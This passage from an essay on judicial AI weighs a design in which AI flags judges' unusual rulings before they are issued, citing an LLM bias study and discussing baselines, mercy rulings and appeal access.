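The opposite arrangement leaves every decision to a judge and uses AI to flag unusual ones before the court issues them. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, suggests flagging decisions that depart from a baseline in ways that look like bias, so that the judge reconsiders them. The New York bail research gives this idea some support. If a program that copies judges' usual habits outperforms the judges themselves, a warning that a decision departs from those habits might often be worth heeding.

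General chatbots would be a bad source for the baseline. In Liu's small test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in an invented discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million when only the company's prestige changed. Statistics on real past rulings would be steadier, but they wouldn't reveal mistakes that most judges share. If nearly every judge gives too much weight to the current charge, a decision that does so will look normal, though comparing it with the defendant's predicted risk could reveal the mistake.

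The system would also flag acts of mercy and rulings on new questions, because they are unusual. The judge has to be free to answer that the unusual decision was deliberate, without the system reporting it to a supervisor, as China's FaXin system does.

This arrangement helps people who can't afford to appeal, because the check takes place before the ruling and costs them nothing. The judge might ignore the flag, but the court could automatically send flagged rulings to a second judge. The arrangement does little for a tenant who has already waited two years for a hearing, and second reviews would take up judges' time and could lengthen the queue.
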